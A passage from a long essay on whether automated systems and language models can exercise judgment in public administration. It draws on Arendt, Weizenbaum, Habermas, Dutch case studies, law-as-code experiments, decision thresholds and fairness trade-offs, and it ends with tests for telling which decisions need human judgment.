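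The files do not determine the answer for a human official either. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that one can interpret a rule so that any action accords with it. But the official has to commit to a reason, for example that the office should bear the risk of its own software. Her colleagues can reject that reason, and they can hold her to it in the next case. A language model can write the same reason, but only experiments can establish whether it affected the model's answer and whether the model would apply it in the next case. Against systems that learn, Kant's regress supports the fairly modest conclusion that someone has to answer for how the system extends past decisions to new cases.

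### Arendt on judging with others

Arendt took her idea of political judgment from Kant's theory of beauty. Someone who calls a painting beautiful cannot prove it but expects others to agree and tries to persuade them. Arendt thought people form political opinions in a similar way. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), she describes considering an issue from the standpoints of people who are absent, and says that the more standpoints a person has in mind, the more valid their conclusion will be.

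She distinguished this from both empathy and counting votes. In a 1960s lecture, she imagined looking at a slum building and asking how she would feel if she had to live there. Her judgment might differ from the tenants', since years of hopelessness may have dulled their outrage. So even an accurate survey of the tenants would not replace her judgment.

In *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), the philosopher Lisa Herzog applies Arendt's ideas to algorithms. She explains that judgment, for Arendt, depends on plurality, the fact that people are equals and yet each distinct, and on natality, their ability to begin something new. People who discuss a common problem may therefore change it as they talk. Suppose a council meets to decide whether to close a half-empty school, and a parent suggests moving the town's clinic into the spare classrooms. The council now has a new option to consider, which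 a calculation comparing the cost of closing the school with the cost of keeping it open would have left out.

A language model could have suggested the clinic, and it could describe how the closure looks to a pensioner, a teacher and a bus driver, perhaps more fully than any councillor would. Arendt would have to answer that the parent belongs to the town. The parent's neighbours can argue with her, she has to win them over, and she will live with the result. If political judgment requires this, no improvement in a machine's suggestions would make it capable of political judgment, though people could still use those suggestions when they judge.

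Arendt left her theory of judgment unfinished when she died in 1975. Herzog notes that scholars still dispute whether she thought judgment belonged to those who act or to those who look on. It is also unclear what should happen when people have considered every standpoint and still disagree, which is normal in politics.

### The Pentagon's percentages

Arendt's essay "Lying in Politics" responded to the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam that newspapers published in 1971. She concluded that the planners "did not judge; they calculated." She wrote that they had been proud of their rationality and eager for formulas that would explain political events as physics explains nature. Their memos put percentages on risks and returns, and gave her the impression that someone had let a computer loose in Southeast Asia.

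A March 1965 memo in the Papers by John McNaughton, an assistant defense secretary, is an example of this style. It divides America's aims into 70% avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% letting the South Vietnamese enjoy a better and freer life. The memo gives readers no way to judge whether 10% was the right weight to give the South Vietnamese in a decision about their own country.

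But the Papers are weaker evidence against calculation than Arendt's phrase suggests. She stresses that the intelligence services had often reported accurately. In 1964, for example, the CIA doubted that the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would quickly bring down the neighbouring countries. The planners disregarded such reports because these did not fit the theory, and because Washington cared so much about its image. They calculated badly by ignoring good data, and an honest calculation might have supported withdrawal.

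### What computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeats Arendt's remark about the planners near the beginning of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes him on his surprise at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program.

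Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. He wrote that computers might reach correct decisions in some cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The longer extract in *Judging Computation* (2024), also by Berry, ends with a second reason: nobody now has a way to make computers wise, so we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This second reason would lapse if someone built a wise computer. The first would apply even to a computer that was always right, so it requires an account of what can be wrong with the basis of a correct decision.

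Weizenbaum (1976) gave part of that account in *A Response to John McCarthy*, his reply to a hostile review by the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but argued that its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs because a computer gains its knowledge through a different history from a person's. He also opposed psychotherapy by machine, even if it removed the symptoms, and pointed out that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too. He feared that patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that this picture of human beings would greatly damage the culture.

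McCarthy once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". In his published review he stood by the question, provided that "tell" became "eventually tell", and especially if the question covered only what one person can reliably teach another. Restricting it to what can be taught leaves out judgment as Kant understood it, because Kant thought nobody could teach judgment. Machine learning has made the wording less important, because engineers can now train a system on judges' decisions without telling it what judges know.

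In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) rejects the argument from different histories. He says that people who are deaf and blind arrive at views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Their case is not very close to that of machines, because they still have human bodies and families who bring them up. Language models are a better test of his claim because they have had no childhood. They can describe shame or grief in words that people recognise, but this leaves open what, if anything, the words mean to them.

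His answer about lobotomy is more effective. If an operation destroys essential parts of someone's personality, he says, it has not cured them. Success has to be defined to take account of such harm, so the remedy is to test a therapy program for side effects, as one tests a drug. By the same reasoning, an office that humiliates claimants has not decided their cases well, and should measure humiliation along with errors. But such tests would miss what Weizenbaum feared most, a gradual change in how everyone thinks about people, because a trial compares patients who used the program with patients who did not, and the change would affect both groups.

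McCarthy also read Weizenbaum's book as hostile to analysing living things into parts. In a draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) remarked that, taken literally, this would rule out medicine. Weizenbaum replied that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance while operating, but should still retain some sense of the patient as a whole person. Similarly, an office with 10,000 debts to collect can handle most of them by calculation, as long as someone there can still see the claimant as a person when it matters.

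McCarthy thought Weizenbaum was wrong to blame rationality for the mistakes made in Vietnam. When the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, one should criticise the assumptions instead. He was right that a bad premise does not discredit arithmetic. But the planners' calculations could not reveal that their assumptions were wrong, and the people who knew this were not among the planners. Someone therefore has to check the assumptions. If a second program checks them, its own assumptions need checking too, which is a practical form of Kant's regress.

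Ten years later, McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, still set no limit on how well programs might come to understand people, though he called this "just an opinion" and thought the problem was not yet ready to attack. He expected that anyone who trusted a program too much would soon learn from events that they were wrong. That is more likely when the person who trusts the program also suffers from its mistakes, but in government it is usually other people who suffer. In a 1972 article that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum had identified a further obstacle to correction, which is that there is nobody to challenge about "what the machine says" if no human is responsible for it.

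### Technical reasoning in politics

In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions are about the best means to a given end, and people can answer them with knowledge of causes. Practical questions are about which ends and norms people should live by, and people can answer them only by discussing them freely with each other. Habermas argued that as governments began to steer the economy, they came to treat politics as the prevention of breakdowns. Citizens could choose between teams of administrators, he thought, but had less and less occasion to discuss how they wanted to live.

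A benefits office faces technical questions, such as how to cut overpayments at the lowest cost, and the practical question of what a society owes to people who lose their jobs. Officials who ask only the technical questions may eventually forget the practical one. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas described how money and administrative power "colonise" parts of life, such as families and schools, where people depend on reaching an understanding.

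He still wanted experts involved. In another essay of the 1960s he argued for a continuing exchange with them under public scrutiny, in which people revise their aims as they learn what is feasible. He rejected both the model in which experts in effect decide and the one he found in Weber, in which politicians choose the values and experts supply the means. His view is an objection to Sætra's decision box, a machine that would look for the best policy after society had given it goals. Many citizens want both lower rents and no building on the fields around their town, and they find out how much they care about each only when someone tells them that they cannot have both. A machine can tell them this, but if it also picks the policy, they lose the chance to change their minds.

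Habermas probably exaggerated how far technical reasoning had displaced other kinds. Voters in rich democracies still argue about migration, abortion and war, often against the advice of administrators, so his account fits government agencies better than elections.

### Having something at stake

Smith thinks machines lack a commitment to the world. A system capable of judgment would have to direct itself at real things, tell them apart from its own representations of them, and distinguish what is actual from what is possible or impossible. It would also have to care about these differences. Smith builds on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that computers "don't give a damn". Suppose a payroll record shows that the claimant worked throughout March, and then the official learns that she spent the month in hospital. The official drops the record because the decision is about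 the woman herself. A program can compare the payroll file with the hospital's file and report a conflict, but on Smith's account it has only compared two representations.

A judge must care about getting the case right, but she can do so without caring who wins. This demand is therefore compatible with the impartiality expected of public officials. Courts disqualify a judge who has a stake in a case, and Weber wanted bureaucrats to work without love or hatred. Smith also calls judgment dispassionate.

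Smith concludes that people should use reckoning systems only when they are prepared to take responsibility for every piece of data, every inference and every way in which the system divides the world into objects. Few officials could honestly accept that responsibility even for a large spreadsheet, and nobody could for a language model with billions of parameters, so the rule would forbid most of the uses governments now plan.

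The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that people often fall short of Smith's ideal too. Smith admits this, but takes comfort that we still complain about the low standard of public debate, which suggests that we have not forgotten what judgment is. Pamuk is not reassured, because we can know that people are capable of judgment without knowing how often they use it or what happens when they use it badly. To decide whether a person should stay involved, she argues, we would need to compare the likelihood and consequences of human and machine failures. Machines are not cruel or self-interested, at least so far, and some decisions that seem to need judgment might go better without a person. She wonders whether her proposal to weigh errors this way is an example of the calculating habit of mind that Smith fears.

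Pamuk also suspects that people change their standard for intelligence as machines become more capable. In the eighteenth century, people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but they began to call arithmetic mindless once machines could do it. Definitions of intelligence that stress commitment to the world could have a similar origin.

Her objection shows that people's ability to judge does not mean every decision needs a person. But the ideal still has a use. If an official never opened a claimant's file, the claimant can tell him that he should have read it and thought about it, and he cannot reply that he is incapable of thinking. If a program that lacks judgment decides the claim, the claimant can only complain about the people who chose to use it.

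### New ends and unclear problems

Herzog applies Arendt's ideas to offices and other workplaces, where people also meet as equals, exchange views and sometimes decide to do something new. She argues that algorithms treat people as "whats" rather than "whos" by placing them in categories. More data makes the categories finer, but in her view they never capture the individual. Algorithms also project past patterns into the future, so they can find new means but not new ends. In her example, treatment for drug addiction was once purely medical and later began to take account of addicts' social circumstances. A program trained on the earlier records might have improved the medical care, but Herzog thinks it could not have started that shift, which took political struggle.

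Some of Herzog's argument has become outdated since 2021. She wrote that AI's achievements were all in narrow domains, and that people can only game an algorithm because trying to convince it makes no sense. A single language model now works on law, medicine and software, and it often changes its answer when a user gives it a reason. But it may also change its answer when the user gives a bad reason or just insists, so it is hard to tell whether the user has persuaded it or gamed it. A model can also propose that a clinic look at its patients' housing. Herzog is still right that a proposal becomes a society's aim only when people take it up, and they may have to fight for it.

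Innerarity, a Spanish political philosopher, argues that AI could not take over democracy even if it were allowed to, because political decisions are the wrong kind of problem for it. Greblo (2025) argues similarly in *Intelligenza politica e intelligenza artificiale*. Algorithms do well where circumstances are stable and well defined, as in chess. In a democracy, voters' moods are volatile, and the premises of a decision are vague and keep changing because they have to reflect what citizens think. For algorithms to do better, the environment would have to be steadier and citizens more predictable, which Greblo considers unrealistic.

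Politicians also fail to foresee how voters will behave, so uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer them to automated systems. More importantly, Greblo also observes that people in a democracy fight about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. When rents rise, tenants may blame landlords, builders may blame planning rules, and others may blame immigration or low interest rates. Each diagnosis calls for different data and a different measure of success. A language model can set out all these diagnoses, but the government's choice among them largely determines who will be worse off.

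Greblo limits his argument to systems trained for specific tasks and regards more general AI as largely imaginary. Current models have made that restriction less useful. Even if he and Innerarity are right, their conclusion gives citizens little protection, because a government can still delegate a decision to a machine that makes it badly. Greblo himself warns that governments may give AI systems tasks for which they are unsuited or lack the necessary legitimacy.

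Pamuk's second objection to Smith, that calculation began to displace judgment in politics long before today's AI, applies to much of this tradition. Arendt was writing about planners who used percentages, and Habermas about administrators. Pamuk suggests that AI may be a product of this trend, or that both may result from deeper economic and social changes. If so, removing AI would not bring judgment back. An official who works through a printed questionnaire with no space for comments is already reckoning. Pamuk concludes that the question belongs to political philosophy, and she tentatively suggests that judgment be reserved for political decisions and reckoning for technical ones.

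Herzog agrees that the trend is old, but she gives a reason to think that algorithms make a difference. Managers have always found complex work expensive to supervise, so they have left their staff some freedom to organise it. Staff could use that freedom to discuss what they were doing and occasionally decide that the goal itself was wrong. Software that assigns and tracks every task can remove that freedom. She describes a team of front-line officials who meet each day to share out their cases. If an algorithm allocates the cases instead, the office saves the time spent meeting, but the team loses its chance to notice that several families have the same unexpected problem.

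Herzog expects lower-ranking staff and people who depend on public services to lose their meetings, while people at the top keep theirs. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, for example, still met after it brought in an agentic platform.

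## The view that judgment moves to those who design the system

Before a program can calculate whether the claimant owes 350 or 150, someone has to specify whether earnings count in the month an employer pays them or in the months she worked. The program then applies that rule to every claimant, but a person chose the rule, perhaps years earlier. Some writers conclude that automation moves judgment from the people who handle cases to the people who build the system, rather than removing it from government. On this view, arguing about whether machines can judge distracts from the more useful questions of who made the choices and whether anyone can hold them to account.

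### Why a calculation needs someone's purpose

The philosopher Daniel Stader starts from Arendt's remark that the Vietnam planners calculated instead of judging. He argues that if judgment and calculation are as different as she thought, one can't replace the other. In his view, the planners did judge, but they wrongly judged that their percentages described the war well enough to act on.

His main argument is that a calculation has no purpose until someone gives it one. An engineer could describe every step a traffic light's controller takes to switch the lamps, and a reader might still not know what a traffic light is, because the description would leave out cars, pedestrians and the wish to avoid collisions. Turning a purpose into a program also takes many smaller decisions. A recipe calls for a dash of salt, and cooks learn from experience how much that is. Someone who builds a cake-baking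 machine has to decide exactly how much salt to add, when, and where in the bowl, and the machine will repeat those decisions however the dough turns out.

The same applies to systems that learn. People label the examples, or decide what counts as success for a program that learns by trial and error. Even when a program sorts unlabelled data into groups, people clean the data and interpret the groups. Stader borrows Arendt's idea of a prejudice as an old judgment that people carry forward without re-examining, and says that people can only use a program's output in this prejudiced way. He accepts that everyone needs such prejudices to get through the day, but thinks users should know which old judgments they are relying on. He therefore wants designers to disclose their assumptions and how they selected their data.

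The argument establishes less than Stader's conclusion suggests. It shows that human judgment always enters somewhere, but only evidence can show how much enters and how good it is. A householder who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees has given it a purpose, but nobody decides at three in the morning whether to heat the house. A minister who tells an AI agent to reduce overpayments has also given it a purpose, but the agent may work out which claimants to write to and what to ask them. When the instruction is vaguer, people have made less of the final decision in advance.

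### From the counter to the design office

Until the 1960s, officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that a girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, and argued that their routines in effect become the policy.

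The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, so officials gradually lost their discretion. By the early 1980s they mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person considered an application only if the student objected.

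Dutch speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could ask why the driver had been in a hurry. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends a fixed fine. Under the new law, drivers could no longer get a fine reduced by proving that a road sign was missing.

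Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survived among the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decided what vague terms should mean in code and which databases to connect. For example, designers turned the student-grant rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Such choices resemble legislation more than casework because they settle a rule for everyone. The main concern is now whether parliament controls the people who write the rules, rather than whether an official treated one student lawfully. In both Dutch cases, politicians never explicitly debated whether the change was desirable.

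It did have advantages, since a program with no field for cars treats a student who drives like any other student. The account is limited to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, mostly under laws with an if-then structure. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later extended the account to organisations that use data science to plan where to intervene.

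### Turning law into code

The American law professor Danielle Keats Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the alterations. An American agency that wants to change a regulation must usually publish a draft and invite comments, but nobody gets to comment when a programmer changes it while coding. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) report in *Code-ifying the Law* that Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were beggars, a word that appeared in no law or official guidance.

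This can happen without programmers intending it, because a program needs an instruction for every situation and statutes leave many situations open. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, points out that because the computer cannot reason about law, the programmer has to make its behaviour match both the letter and the intent of the statute.

Programmers can implement the same law very differently, even one that looks as easy to code as any, such as a speed limit. In one study, researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that counted violations and issued tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Someone who drives too fast for ten minutes may have committed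 one offence or hundreds, and the law didn't specify which because it wasn't written for continuous measurement. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, such as those that occurred on hills even with cruise control set at the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that, when asked, all but one of the programmers refused to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the one who agreed did so on condition that she could write in an exemption for herself.

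Even people with legal training encode the same legislation differently. For *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) had legally trained people encode Australian legislation over two weeks, and examined what happened when they agreed on key terms before coding independently. *ICAIL 2021*, an account of the conference where the work was presented, reports that the similarity between the three coders' rules rose from 16% to 38% after cleaning. With so few coders and no standard way to measure similarity, these percentages are only a rough guide, but even the higher one leaves much of the encoding to the individual coder.

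Escher and colleagues gave 15 teams a passage from the American bankruptcy code and watched them spend up to five hours building a tool to tell people which of their debts bankruptcy could cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Under the passage, bankruptcy does not cancel debts for fraud or for child support, and it cancels certain student debts only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each kind of debt needs separate treatment, but only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each type of team. Several teams thought fraudsters could escape their debts by enrolling as students.

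Courts don't agree on what "undue hardship" means. Most apply a strict test with three conditions, while some weigh all the circumstances. None of the nine teams without a law student noticed the ambiguity. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student debt as permanent. All the law students noticed it, but five of the six teams that had one made the test stricter than judges do. Many replaced the courts' "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number. Courts have cancelled the debts of people above that line.

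Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were.

The participants were students and recent graduates working for a few hours, so an experienced software company would probably avoid the more obvious mistakes, but it would still find a number easier to code than a judgment about someone's circumstances. The study also complicates the claim that judgment moves to the designers. The team that left out hardship decided against every student debtor without realising there was anything to decide. It took over a judge's power without exercising judgment, if judgment means deciding a case well and answering for it.

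### The objective and the data

Systems that learn from past cases need fewer explicit rules, but someone has to choose their objective. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whom to investigate. Three models could all be very accurate but flag different people because they predict different things. One that predicts overpayments may flag the woman who received three months' wages at once. One that predicts deliberate concealment may not flag her, because her employer reported the payment. One that predicts how much money the office will recover may flag people who pay immediately because official letters frighten them.

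The designers' choice of what a system predicts can greatly affect whom it selects. In 2019 the health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a system that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had it predict medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the system underestimated Black patients' needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

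Designers also decide what information a system can use. If the database has fields for employer, amount and date but none for what a clerk said on the telephone, the call cannot affect the result. Officials may then stop asking about calls. At a workshop described in The Regulatory Review's *Should Robots Make Law?*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum warned that people may change how they think about information to fit the categories in their software. Old files also reflect earlier decisions about whom to inspect. If inspectors used to check cleaners far more often than consultants, the files will contain more dishonest cleaners, and a model trained on them will send inspectors back to the cleaners.

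### What a threshold implies

A score leads to a decision only after someone has set a threshold, and any threshold implies a comparison of two harms. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *a* the harm of refusing an honest claimant, and *b* the harm of paying a dishonest one. Suppose that correct decisions do no harm. Withholding the payment then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, since the claimant is honest with probability 1 − *p*. Paying has an expected harm of *pb*. The office should withhold the payment only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which is the same as

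*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If refusing an honest claimant is four times as bad as paying a dishonest one, the threshold for refusing a claim is a 0.8 probability that the claimant is dishonest. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A claimant with a score of 0.6 is paid in the first case and refused in the second, although the model, the data and her file are the same.

The formula also works in reverse, so an office with a threshold of 0.9 is acting as if a wrongful refusal were nine times as bad as a wrongful payment. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and a ratio of ten to one gives a threshold of about 0.91. A programmer who leaves the software at its default of 0.5 treats the two harms as equal, perhaps without having thought about them.

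The formula works only if the scores are reliable, meaning that about 60% of claims with a score of 0.6 are fraudulent. It also treats *a* as a single number. Losing a month's benefit harms a woman with no savings much more than a woman whose parents can lend her the rent, so setting one threshold for everybody means deciding to ignore that difference. A milder response would justify a lower threshold, because a letter asking for payslips does an honest claimant less harm than a stopped payment.

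### Two groups and one system

Suppose half of the claimants in group A have undeclared earnings, but only a fifth of those in group B. The system seems to treat the groups equally, because in both, 80% of the people it flags have undeclared earnings, and it flags 80% of those who have them. With 1,000 claimants in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with undeclared earnings | 500 | 200 |
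| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Innocent claimants | 500 | 800 |
| Share of the innocent wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to come under suspicion as an innocent person in group B. Better programming cannot remove the gap while the other two percentages stay equal at 80%. If *r* is the share of a group with undeclared earnings, *v* the share of flags that are right and *c* the share of true cases caught, then the share of innocent people flagged is

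*r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. When *v* and *c* are the same for both groups and *r* differs, the result must differ too, unless the system never flags an innocent person or never catches a guilty one.

The question had become urgent a year earlier, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that sold it replied, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

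The benefits office could reduce the share of innocent people it flags in group A to 5%. If it also wanted 80% of its flags there to be correct, it could flag only 125 people, 100 of them correctly. It would then catch 20% of the true cases in group A, compared with 80% in group B. Or it could equalise the shares of innocent people flagged by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, which would help nobody.

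A computer can list these options and work out the consequences of each, but those results do not settle which inequality is worst. An innocent person in group A cares about her chance of coming under suspicion. A taxpayer may care more that the office looks equally hard for undeclared earnings everywhere, and someone who has been flagged may want a flag to mean the same for her as for anyone else. The office could minimise total harm by applying the threshold formula to everybody. That would count each wrongful refusal equally, whoever suffered it, but people who object to the gap think that concentrating such refusals in one group makes them worse. The office could add a penalty for unequal treatment, but somebody would first have to decide how large it should be.

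### Exceptions, instructions and training

Designers also decide what happens to cases that do not fit. If a payroll record is missing, a program can assume the claimant earned nothing, stop her benefit or send the file to an official. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust. They also recommend promising that a member of staff will look at anyone's situation on request. This promise helps only people who realise their case is unusual and know how to ask.

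In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that law enforcement should allow everyone some leniency. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that the police would miss or overlook most offences, so a machine that catches every offence makes the law harsher than legislators intended. They therefore recommend that an agency that automates detection deliberately keep people, and some inefficiency, at another stage, such as the decision to punish.

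With a language model, an office can write its policy in ordinary sentences. It might tell the model to accept a clerk's advice as an excuse unless a later letter contradicted it, and to pass doubtful cases to an official. Citizens can read such instructions more easily than code. But the instructions do not define exactly what counts as doubtful, so the model's training determines that. After initial training on text, the company that made the model adjusted it to favour answers that human raters approved of or that fit written principles. This may have made the model more or less likely to accept claimants' accounts, even if nobody at the company thought about benefits. When the company replaces the model with a newer one, outcomes may change even though the law and the instructions stay the same.

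Some results are hard to trace to anyone's judgment. Stader discusses Delphi, a research program trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from online workers. When he asked whether one may kill a tyrant, it answered that this was wrong, but when he wrote "Tyrant" with a capital letter, it answered that this was okay. The developers chose the data and can answer for releasing the program, but neither they nor the workers decided that a capital letter should matter.

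### Judgment made once, for everyone

A caseworker who misunderstands a word such as "reasonably" harms only the people whose files she handles, and her colleagues may understand it correctly, but a designer's mistake affects everyone whose case the system handles. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, billed people for debts they did not owe because it used one faulty method of estimating income. Designers also make their decisions before seeing any claimant's case, often work for a contractor, and are not elected.

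Voters did not choose the caseworkers either, but over the twentieth century legislatures and courts developed ways to control them, such as requiring them to give reasons, having superiors check their work, and letting people appeal. These controls are poorly suited to designers. Citron observes that American courts decide how much procedure a person should get by weighing its cost against its benefit. Deciphering a program is expensive up front, while the benefit of correcting it builds up over many cases, most of which are not before the court.

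The objection holds even if the designers choose well. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a company whose chief executive is a better social thinker than anyone in the government that buys her software. She builds in sounder principles than the government asked for, and the community is better off. But the officials who use the software do not understand how it produces decisions, so they cannot give citizens the real reasons for them. If answering to the governed is part of democracy, and not just a means to better results, the community has become less democratic.

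Those who think judgment has merely moved can reply that it is now easier to inspect. Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament review the digital version of a law before it takes effect, that auditors examine the systems of large agencies, and that agencies put their decision trees online. If an office publishes a threshold of 0.8, members of parliament can infer that it treats refusing an honest claimant as four times as bad as paying a dishonest one, and they can debate that ratio. They could not have got such a ratio from 300 caseworkers, who would each have used a different one, perhaps without knowing what it was.

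How well this works depends on the system. Anyone with some training can check a decision tree, but publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would give parliament nothing to debate. Parliament would need to see how the model decides a range of test cases. Publishing the details of a fraud-detection model would also help people evade it. Loi and Spielkamp accept that an agency can sometimes answer to the public indirectly, by opening its systems to auditors.

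Bovens and Zouridis concede that a large welfare state can no longer account for every individual decision, and they offer openness about the system as a partial substitute. This openness would let citizens argue about how the office should treat claimants in general. The woman the clerk misinformed could read the published rules and learn why she had to pay, but she would still need to find someone with the power to make an exception.

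## Tests for telling decisions that need judgment from those that do not

An office could give routine cases to a program and leave exceptions to officials who may depart from the rules, but it would need a way to tell the two apart. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have proposed several tests, and some legislatures have written their own into law. Most people who propose such tests agree with Hobbes that calculation can do much of a government's work, and with Arendt that it cannot do all of it, but they disagree about which decisions need judgment.

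Five decisions help to compare the tests. An office registers a car once the owner has proved her identity, ownership and insurance and paid the fee. Another office grants a disability benefit if the claimant's condition prevents her from working. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home on bail or stays in jail until his trial. A parliament sets the rate of a carbon tax. A president pardons a lawfully convicted person.

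### Routine and unfamiliar decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the American political scientist Herbert Simon divided decisions into programmed and nonprogrammed ones. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has a definite procedure for making it, such as calculating the pay of an employee who has been ill. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, lacks a clear structure, or matters enough to deserve individual treatment. One of his examples was General Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. Simon regarded the two types as ends of a scale, with most decisions in between.

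By this test, a machine can register cars, but people should set the carbon tax. Bail is harder to classify. Judges rule on it every day, which makes it look like a programmed decision, but a wrong ruling can make a defendant lose his job or put someone else in danger.

The test also depends on what an organisation already does. Dutch police officers and prosecutors could use judgment and consider a driver's reasons for speeding until the 1990 system fixed the fines, which made the decisions programmed. Simon's distinction correctly describes both arrangements but gives no reason to prefer either.

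Simon thought people solve unfamiliar problems by processing information, and he expected computers to learn to do the same, so he did not mean nonprogrammed decisions to stay with people permanently. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg began to question Simon's view of intuition in *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977). If Simon was right, his test shows only which decisions are ready for automation now.

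### Political and technical decisions

Pamuk noticed that Smith never explained how to recognise tasks that need judgment. She suggests that political decisions need it and purely technical ones do not, drawing on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who follows Arendt.

Coeckelbergh does not propose this test himself, and he thinks the issues that AI raises are almost always political. If he is right, nearly every decision involving AI would need judgment, and the test would rule out very few. The test also misses decisions that need judgment without being political. People who agree about the aims of the welfare state can still find it difficult to say whether a claimant could reasonably have known that the office had overpaid her.

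The political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger make a narrower distinction, between choosing goals and choosing the means to reach them. They think algorithms work best when the goal is clear and stable, and when similar decisions come up often enough for a system to learn from them. Abortion law meets neither condition, because citizens disagree about what the problem is, and a system can't learn from past decisions that no one can label right or wrong. Unemployment is an intermediate case. Almost everyone wants less of it, so evidence about how a tax would affect jobs is relevant, but recessions differ from one another and there have been too few to learn much from. The best candidates for automation are decisions in which officials apply a settled policy to many similar cases.

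This test allows calculation to settle part of the design of a carbon tax. Once parliament has voted to cut emissions by 40%, an economic model can estimate the tax rate needed. But a high rate takes a larger share of income from a poor family in a draughty house than from a rich family, while a ban on new gas boilers would put more of the cost on people about to replace theirs. Parliament may have agreed on the 40% without agreeing on who should pay for it, so choosing the means reopens the argument about ends. König and Wenzelburger accept that choosing a policy instrument can become political, and claim only that it is usually less political than choosing a goal.

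### Predictions that someone can check

Someone who sees dark clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. Someone who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use this contrast to identify decisions that machine learning can improve. They write the effect of an action on the payoff as

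dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀),

where π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, such as rain. The term ∂π/∂X₀ is what the action contributes directly. For an umbrella it depends on how much it rains, so estimating it takes a prediction. The product (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀) is what the action contributes by changing the outcome, and estimating it takes knowledge of causes. An umbrella does not affect the weather, so for umbrellas the product is zero. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so for rain dances the direct term is zero.

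A decision suits prediction if people know how much they value each result and the action does not change the predicted outcome. Someone must also be able to check the forecasts against what happened.

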